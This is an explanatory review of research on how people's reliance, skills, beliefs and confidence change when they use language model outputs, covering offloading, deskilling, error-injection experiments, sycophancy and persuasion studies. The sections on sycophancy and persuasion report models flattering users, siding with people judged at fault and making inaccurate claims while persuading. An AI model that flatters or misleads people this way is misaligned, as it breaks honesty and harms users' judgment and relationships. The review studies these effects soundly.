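# How people think with language model outputs: what research has measured and why the consequences remain unsettled

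## What is being asked, and what would count as a consequence

Research on how people think with language model outputs examines what happens to people's judgment, beliefs, knowledge and skills when they use text written by a large language model. A large language model (LLM, or "the model" for short) is a computer system that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then answers questions and produces writing or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Psychologists, education researchers, economists and computer scientists study the subject with different methods and often with different ideas of what would count as harm. The popular question of whether AI is making people stupid combines several things that researchers measure separately, and the same people can improve on one of them while declining on another.

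*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature up to October 2026 and finds that most of it concerns individual performance over minutes to weeks. Claims about the effects of years of use, good or bad, are therefore extrapolations.

### Reliance and cognitive offloading

A person relies on a model when they adopt its output in their own answer, decision or work. Researchers can count reliance because it is a behavior. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from trust, an attitude that may lead to reliance. For example, someone with a deadline may distrust an answer and paste it in anyway. The same paper points out that if researchers record only what users submit, as they usually do, they cannot tell a user who checked an answer carefully before accepting it from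 one who never read it.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output when one could have rejected it. This definition works well for questions with an answer key, but essays and advice have none. For these cases, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes judging reliance by its results. Under this definition, a person overrelies if they use the model and don't get the outcome they wanted, and underrelies if they don't use the model and miss an outcome it would have given them. This changes when researchers need to measure reliance. They can detect a wrong date in a factual answer immediately, but bad advice may take days or weeks to lead to a bad outcome, which a test at the end of the session would miss.

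Cognitive offloading, a wider term, means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. People did this with written lists and calculators long before LLMs. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a search engine takes over remembering and a calculator takes over computation, while an LLM can also take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. They distinguish dependent offloading, in which the user lets the model do the core thinking and accepts the product with little evaluation, from autonomous offloading, in which the user compares the model's ideas with their own and keeps control of the result. When they surveyed 589 students and early-career workers in three waves, the two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). Both were associated with similar immediate benefits, which suggests that users may have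 trouble telling from experience which habit they have. However, the researchers asked participants for their impressions of their own abilities and did not test those abilities.

### Performance with the model and without it

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the model available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the model. This distinction comes from an older one in the psychology of learning, between performance and learning, which *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies to LLMs. Performance is what an observer sees during the task, with whatever supports are present. Learning is a lasting change, which shows in retention (still being able to do the task later) and transfer (being able to apply what was learned to new problems). A student who crams the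 night before an exam may perform well and remember little a month later.

Yan and colleagues think that much research on AI in education has blurred this distinction. They cite a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 69 earlier studies. It set out to measure "student learning" but reported a large gain in "academic performance", which they think probably reflects success on the immediate task.

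A person's score with an assistant can't be used to infer their score without one, and the two can even move in opposite directions. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a game, trying to hold as many of 64 discs as they could. The 111 players with an AI assistant finished the assisted round with about 27 discs on average, against fewer than 22 for the 100 players without one. In later rounds without help, the researchers found no reliable advantage for players who had been given the assistant. Across 97 participants, higher scores with help were associated with lower scores without it (a correlation of −0.31). The assistant did not necessarily cause harm, since weaker players may have relied on it more, which would have given them high assisted scores and low unassisted ones.

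Unaided ability might suffer through deskilling, which is losing a skill one already had, or never-skilling, which is failing to acquire a skill because the model did the work that would have been practice. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced both terms along with a third, mis-skilling, which is learning the wrong thing by absorbing the model's errors. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with an older meaning of "deskilling", a reduction in the skill that a task requires. A new tool can deskill a job in that sense while the people doing it keep their skills. Here the word always refers to a person's loss of skill.

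Never-skilling is the harder of these losses to detect. A trainee who never learned to read a scan has no higher earlier score, so their record will show no decline. Researchers can find the loss only by comparing the trainee with others who learned without the model.

### Random assignment and effect size

For that comparison to be fair, the two groups of trainees have to be alike in other respects. The standard way to achieve this is random assignment, in which chance decides who gets the model. With enough people, the groups then start out similar on average in talent, motivation and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. Surveys don't assign use at random, so when heavy users of a model score worse than light users, using it may have lowered their scores, or people who were already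 struggling may have turned to it.

Researchers usually express the difference between two groups as an effect size, written d or given in standard deviations (SD), which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people who had just lost an AI assistant solved 57% of the final fraction problems, while people who had never had one solved 74%. Dividing this gap of 0.17 by the spread of about 0.38 gives an effect size of 0.45. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person who had lost the assistant would be at about the 33rd percentile of the other group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Effect size doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, so an effect of 0.45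 a minute after the assistant is removed could disappear by the next day or grow with every week of use.

### Whose ability is under test

Even a perfect experiment would not settle whose ability researchers should measure. Riva and colleagues distinguish three objects of assessment. The first is the individual, tested for unaided performance, retention, transfer and the ability to spot errors. The second is the organisation, assessed by whether knowledge passes between teams and survives when staff leave, and whether people still come up with different solutions. The third is the person and the model together, assessed by the pair's joint output, its reliability and how well the person oversees the model.

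Whether using a model counts as a gain or a loss can depend on which outcome is measured. In a hypothetical case, an analyst scores 60 out of 100 on a test of report writing when working alone and 90 when using a model. After some months of using the model, she takes an equivalent test alone and scores 55. A manager interested in the reports she delivers would correctly record a gain of 30 points, while a teacher interested in what she can do alone would correctly record a loss of 5. Her scores are not enough to determine whether her firm is better off, which depends on factors such as whether her colleagues could carry on if she resigned or the model went down.

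Whether the analyst benefits overall depends on how often she has the model and what her average score is compared with. If the model is available for a share *p* of her work, her average score is 90*p* + 55(1 − *p*), which exceeds her original 60 when *p* is greater than one seventh. But 60 may be the wrong comparison. Suppose a similar colleague spent the same months practising alone and rose from 60 to 70. Without the model, the analyst would then score 15 points below her colleague, mostly because of never-skilling, and she would need the model for more than three sevenths of her work to average above 70. The formula also treats the 90 and the 55 as independent, which they may not be. People use their own knowledge to check a model's report for mistakes, so if hers fades, the 90 may also fall on the occasions when the model is wrong. Finally, with a single analyst and no comparison group,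 a drop of 5 points could be chance variation.

### Skills and basic abilities

A lower score on report writing would also not show how far the loss extends. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) divides what people might lose into two kinds. Skills are learned behaviours that draw on relevant knowledge and improve with practice, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities used in many tasks, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. The analyst's score of 55 concerns a skill. Only a test without report writing could show whether her working memory had changed. The paper treats knowledge, meaning information that a person has learned and can retrieve, as a separate matter, and a model may affect it even where no skill is involved.

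Losing a skill is less alarming than a decline in working memory, which would affect everything a person did. People can relearn a skill or decide to live without it, as many have done with long division.

### Three positions

One view is that habitual use erodes competence. Liu and colleagues argue that if the effects they found after 10 to 15 minutes accumulate with sustained use, AI systems risk eroding the abilities they are supposed to support. They give two reasons why the effects might accumulate. Fast answers may change how long people expect a task to take, making unaided work feel more burdensome and further help more attractive. And people who seldom struggle with a problem may never find out what they are capable of, which makes them quicker to give up. But Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects build up or fade, or whether they last even a few hours. Klein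 and Klein (2025), in *The extended hollowed mind*, describe the feared result as a "hollowed mind", a dependency in which ready answers let people skip the effort that deep learning requires. They too acknowledge that direct long-term evidence is limited because the technology is so new.

Cash and colleagues hold a narrower view. They expect that handing practice of a skill over to a model will "almost certainly" impair learning of that skill, and they think skills people already have may decay from disuse. They think basic abilities may be more resilient, partly because decades of attempts to raise them through training have mostly failed, which suggests they may also be hard to lower. They also think much depends on how people use the model, such as whether a student asks for a hint or submits the model's answer. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood,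 might affect basic abilities, since schooling seems to change these modestly.

The remaining position questions the unaided test itself. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) report that Tetris players can turn a falling shape in their heads, which takes about a second, or press a button and see it turn in about a third of that time. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should count as thinking when part of it happens outside. They extend the claim to beliefs. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that he believed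 the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind. On this view, taking the notebook away would lower his competence, just as removing part of his brain would, so testing him without it would be an odd way to measure how well he thinks.

Clark has since applied the idea to AI. In a 2025 article quoted in Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'*, he wrote that "the brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done." According to New Scientist, he sees offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about what happens to people who depend on online services when a power cut or cyberattack makes those services unavailable. *Doom Researching* (2026) credits him with the phrase "extended cognitive hygiene" for the care people should take in choosing which mental work to let a machine do.

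Clark and Chalmers themselves discuss an objection to their argument that they call the Naked Mind. It holds that real cognition is the package of abilities a person can bring to any situation, regardless of which tools are available. They grant that this package is interesting in its own right, but reply that a reliably available tool belongs to it too. Other philosophers accept that tools support thinking but deny that they are ever literally parts of a mind, a view that *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces this dispute to early critics of the thesis such as Adams and Aizawa, and adds that even if the dispute is unresolved, disrupting a tool on which someone's reasoning depends requires justification.

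Clark and Chalmers based Otto's case on four features, two of which cause problems for LLMs. Otto consults the notebook constantly, can get at its contents easily, accepts what he finds there automatically, and endorsed the information when he wrote it down. A model that composes a new answer each time would usually lack the last feature, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether it is necessary. The bigger problem is automatic acceptance, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues is the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. On this view, a person who uses an LLM well is consulting it and has not made it part of their mind. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notion of an "AI extender", which drops the requirement of automatic acceptance and includes the risk that the extended ability withers. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) write more cautiously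 that outside resources can "on occasion" form part of what makes up a person's mental states.

Klein and Klein raise a different objection. They accept treating AI as an extension of the mind for a one-off job such as fixing a software bug, but not when the purpose is to build lasting knowledge, because then the aim is to develop the person's own ability. This distinction seems right, though limited. An unaided exam is the proper test for a trainee surgeon learning anatomy, but a poor one for an accountant who will always work with a spreadsheet.

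Liu and colleagues' worry and the narrower view of Cash and colleagues differ over how far losses spread and whether they build up. This is a factual disagreement that longer studies with the right tests could in principle settle. Clark's extended-mind argument is compatible with both views, because he could accept every measured decline in unaided performance and still hold that researchers should measure the person and the model together. Data can inform the choice of what to measure, for instance by showing how often people lose access to their tools or how well they catch a model's errors, but that choice also depends partly on what people want their abilities for.

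The consequences are unsettled in the sense that the findings so far are compatible with more than one of these positions. Someone who fears erosion can take the analyst's 55 as the start of a long decline. Cash and colleagues could treat it as a result of neglecting one skill, and an extended-mind theorist could question the decision to take her model away.

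## Experiments in which the model is sometimes wrong

To see whether people reject a model's mistakes, researchers have to know which of its answers are wrong, so some make the model give wrong answers on purpose. They record how often people adopt its correct and incorrect answers, and they give the same questions to a comparison group that has no model. They need this group because someone who agrees with a wrong answer may have given it without the model.

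Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose a woman answers 60 of 100 questions correctly by herself, then copies every answer from a model that is right on 80. Her score rises by 20 points, but she now misses all 20 questions that the model got wrong. She would have answered about 12 of those correctly by herself, if they were no harder for her than the others. A colleague could also score 80 by catching some of the model's errors and wrongly rejecting some of its correct answers.

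### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this type with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a "System 3", reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's head. They call adopting a System 3 answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They reserve "cognitive offloading", which most researchers use more broadly, for cases in which the person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about it.

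Shaw and Nave gave participants seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The survey included a chat window running GPT-4o, which participants could use or ignore. For each puzzle, randomly chosen hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

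In Study 1, the 121 people who worked without the model solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave summarise these differences as +25 and −15 percentage points, though the loss is closer to 14. Because the model was right about half the time, people with access solved about 51% overall, so the average alone would suggest a modest benefit of about five points.

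People opened the chat window on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the model's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the harm, because many of the people who adopted a wrong answer would have made the same error alone. People without the model also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and wrong answers on this test are mostly the tempting ones that the model was giving. The 14-point gap between the groups is a better measure of the harm from the model's wrong answers.

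For the same reason, adopting a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone surrendered, though Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. Across their studies, when people consulted the model and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. But if someone had already thought of 10 cents, getting the same answer from the model would look like confirmation. From final answers alone, researchers can't tell this person apart from someone who never thought about the puzzle.

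Access to the model also made people more confident. Participants in Study 1 rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 with the model and 65.3 without it. If we read these ratings as the percentage of answers people expected to get right, both groups were overconfident, and access raised confidence by about 12 points and accuracy by about 5. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the model were not reliably less confident, although nobody had told them which answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

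Study 2 added time pressure. Its 485 participants could use the model on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when the model was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% without a limit. Accuracy with a correct model under the time limit was therefore higher than unaided accuracy without a limit. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

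In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They offered about half of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious of the model. They still accepted more than half of its errors. Because the same participants received both pay and feedback, we can't tell which of them helped.

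Across the three studies, the model's wrong answers reduced accuracy less among people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test or said they enjoy effortful thinking, and more among people who trusted AI more. In Study 1, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust was the most consistent predictor, since in Study 2 neither reasoning scores nor enjoyment of thinking reliably predicted whether people followed the model once they had consulted it. However, participants answered the trust questions after doing the puzzles, so their experience with the model may have influenced what they said.

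### How often the model has to be right

The two effects in Study 1 imply a break-even point for the model's accuracy. If access always raises people's accuracy by 25 points when the model is right and lowers it by 15 points when the model is wrong, the gains and losses balance when 25*a* = 15(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right. This gives *a* = 15/40, or 37.5%. Above that level, access would raise average accuracy. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 21 points.

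The calculation assumes that both effects stay the same at any error rate, which is doubtful. People may check a model's answers less when they rarely see it make mistakes, so each rare error could lower their scores more than the errors in Study 1 did. But people who solve 45.8% of the puzzles alone can lose at most 45.8 points. If they lost all 45.8 points whenever the model was wrong, and still gained 25 points whenever it was right, the model would need to be right 65% of the time for them to break even. For puzzles like these, less checking alone would therefore not make a highly accurate model harmful on average.

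The user's own ability also matters. The same calculation with the unrounded figures from Study 1 and the two groups in Study 3 gives quite different results:

| Group in Shaw and Nave | Correct without the model | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Break-even accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
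| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at catching the model's errors, but the model also had to be more accurate before it helped them. People given pay and feedback solved many more puzzles alone, so a correct answer from the model helped them less and a wrong one hurt them more. The break-even points for Study 3 are rough because each participant did only one puzzle without the model.

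Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the model, so they would benefit once the model was more accurate than they were. In each row of the table, the break-even point is about ten points below people's unaided accuracy, so people did somewhat better than they would have by copying every answer. They may have caught some of the model's errors, or they may have consulted it mostly on puzzles they couldn't do.

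Shaw and Nave spread the model's errors at random, but outside the laboratory a model's errors may cluster on particular kinds of question. If people would have answered those questions correctly on their own, the losses will be larger. The calculation also assumes that all answers matter equally. If an extra error does ten times as much harm as an extra correct answer does good, the break-even point in Study 1 rises from 37.5% to 86%.

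### Whether surrender is irrational

People in Study 1 were right to use the model, judged by average accuracy, even though half of its answers were wrong. They also had no particular reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system "may be adaptive or even optimal". In an April 2026 call, Nave was asked whether people become dumber when they use AI. Nave replied that if the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it", according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026).

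This reply is incomplete, because people who need to ask a question don't know in advance whether the answer will be right. At best, they know roughly how often the model is right about questions of that kind. Doing better than they would without the model is also a low standard. Someone who consulted the model and then checked its answer could do better still, and Shaw pointed out in the same call that people can check the answers to these puzzles fairly easily. Study 3 suggests that many participants could have checked more than they usually did. But checking takes effort, and skipping it seems reasonable when nothing depends on the answer.

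Surrender is harder to defend when people can't tell which side of the break-even point they are on. Shaw worries that people start with strategic offloading on tasks that models do well, such as coding, and gradually come to rely on them for everything, including questions on which they are less accurate. This is plausible, but the experiments could not test it because each participant did one kind of puzzle in a single session. Nave also expects people who let everything pass through their minds "with very minimal processing" to lose some capacity to judge and think deeply. If he is right, even someone who surrenders only to highly accurate models could suffer this loss, which the break-even calculation does not include.

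### Response length and added friction

People can miss errors even when their only task is to find them. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants had an estimated 25% chance of recognizing a wrong answer if it was short, 54% if it was of medium length and 31% if it was long. For correct answers, their estimated chance of judging correctly ranged from about 71% to 81%. Random guessing would have caught half the wrong answers, so participants did worse than chance on the short and long ones.

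The advantage of medium-length answers is much less certain. The plausible range for wrong answers of medium length (36% to 71%) overlaps with the range for long ones (17% to 49%). There were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so each estimate depends on a few questions, and errors may have been easier to spot on the questions with medium-length answers. The experiment also cannot show how much GPT-5's answers misled people, because no group judged the questions without them.

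Pay and immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's third study, but such feedback is rare in ordinary use because someone who could grade an answer immediately would seldom need to ask for it. Designers can instead make an answer harder to accept without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that add friction, in a 2021 experiment with 199 American adults. Riva and colleagues report that the friction reduced overreliance but that people liked it less. The advice came from an older type of AI that recommended decisions and did not generate text, so the result may not carry over to LLMs. A company whose customers can switch to a more agreeable product would also have little incentive to add friction. Riva and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that requiring only less competent users to give their own judgment before they see the model's advice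 might reduce the annoyance.

### People and models working together

None of these experiments compares a person using a model with the model working alone. That comparison matters to anyone who thinks researchers should assess the person and the model together, because the pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the model alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them tested older AI systems that classified or predicted things. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The average loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, there was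 an average gain of 0.19. That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same setup for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern, but their analysis compared different experiments, and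 the tasks on which people are better may differ in other ways.

The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically and that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in its October 2026 results and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. That gap was smaller where people and AI divided the work. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. Both analyses give averages over tasks that researchers chose to study, so neither shows whether a particular firm's staff improve on the model they use.

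Averages also hide differences between people. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 American freelancers who averaged nearly ten years' experience in their occupations. In 386 sessions, the freelancers produced spreadsheets, slide decks and other documents of the kind their work requires, each time with one of five AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps). The agents included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in versions available in early 2026. Shao and colleagues modelled the score for each session as the agent's skill plus the worker's skill plus random noise. They could separate the two skills because the same people worked with different agents.

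They then compared the results with those of the same agents working alone, under instructions written by AI researchers. The most skilled quarter of workers beat the agent in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter in 27%. This gap may partly reflect luck, because Shao and colleagues estimated workers' skill from the same sessions used in the comparison, so workers who were lucky in those sessions would tend to both land in the top group and win more often. The scores also all came from an automated grader, although they agreed fairly well with official scores on a sample (a correlation of 0.72).

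Other results from the study don't depend on that grouping. Sessions in which workers showed more signs of skilled AI use, such as clarifying their goal, scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.26), while the number of messages they sent made no detectable difference. Codex did slightly better than Claude Code when the agents worked alone, but Claude Code did better with people, so an agent's performance alone is an imperfect guide to how well people will do with it.

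*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme example. In this trial, which ran from August to October 2024, 1,298 British adults read descriptions of everyday medical problems. They had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did about as well as the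 control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were relevant, and the conditions people chose were hardly more likely to be relevant than the models' suggestions.

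Shaw and Nave's participants often accepted answers they should have rejected, whereas many of Bean and colleagues' participants failed to use correct answers the model gave them. The tasks may explain much of the difference. In the puzzles, the model already had the question and gave one definite answer, while people in the medical trial had to decide what to tell the model and then choose among several suggestions. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and they did well on different scenarios.

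## Experiments on belief and confidence

The puzzles and medical scenarios above had reference answers, so researchers could count people's errors. But people also ask models questions without reference answers, such as whether they owe a friend an apology or whether a policy is a good idea. For these questions, researchers usually measure how much an exchange changes someone's opinion and how sure they are afterwards. The results are harder to interpret because a change of opinion can be an improvement or a mistake.

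### Models that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is by giving 11 models thousands of descriptions of actions people had taken or were considering. They report that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because human replies to general requests for advice endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so about 48 points more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

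Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe three experiments in a 2025 preprint. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale (roughly 5.2 against 4.2) and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model 8 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

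In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Participants who believed the reply came from a human trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but it had about the same effect on both groups' judgment.

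These experiments compare approval with condemnation. Cheng and colleagues included neither a group that received no reply nor a neutral model, partly because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap in the live chats could therefore mean that the approving model raised people's opinion of their own conduct, that the critical model lowered it, or both. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in those chats, whereas the imagined disputes had at least a community verdict.

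In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether chatting with a language model would move people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, and others depended on the person's values, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Chance then determined whether they decided straight away without a chat, chatted for about three minutes with a version of GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 set up to resemble ChatGPT, or chatted with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

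| Condition in Conlon and Schwardmann | Share of the model's considerations that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 SD |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. The accuracy result is the better evidence that people's judgment improved, because on tasks without a correct answer, people may have moved closer together either by learning something or by all moving towards the model's opinion.

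### Why the two results differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, which is in the same direction as Cheng and colleagues' finding. The results seem to conflict because Conlon and Schwardmann also included a group without a chat. On average, even people who chatted with the more sycophantic model were no further apart than people who decided alone.

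The tasks also differ in what a model can contribute. In the economic decisions, the user's opening message described the problem, and the model could add a fact, a calculation or a consideration the user had overlooked. In a personal conflict, the model has only one side's account, and Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. People may find it harder to admit they treated a friend badly than to revise an estimate of a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity, but they describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised political issues.

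Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. If a model shifts its honest assessment by *b* towards the user's side, and the user subtracts the shift they expect, *e*, the user's belief is off by *b* − *e*. If people are used to ordinary chatbots, *b* and *e* are about equal and the useful information gets through. If a model is more sycophantic than they expect, *b* exceeds *e*. The theory fits the finding that choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly, although those people may differ from others in many ways. It fits less well with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants described the approving model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

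A single experiment could test these explanations. Researchers would give the same people both personal conflicts and economic decisions, and randomly assign each person to no chat, an ordinary model, an approving model or a critical model. If the ordinary model made people more certain that they were right in their conflicts, compared with no chat, but still narrowed the gap on economic decisions, the type of task would explain much of the difference. If only the critical model changed how people saw their conflicts, Cheng and colleagues' result would mostly reflect the effect of criticism. To learn whose judgment had improved, the researchers would also need the other person's account of each conflict and outside judges to read both accounts. Riva and colleagues also call for direct comparisons.

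People's preferences may depend on the comparison too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred approval to condemnation, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Users may prefer about as much agreement as they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026. All gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, but sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024.

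### Persuasion

In persuasion experiments, researchers choose which position the model argues for, whereas a sycophantic model follows the user's leaning. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and rated it again. In the average condition, they ended up about 9 points closer to the model's position than a control group did.

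Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The most effective of eight strategies was to provide facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

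Much of the evidence was wrong, which makes this result harder to interpret as people learning from evidence. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, but they didn't reliably make it less persuasive either.

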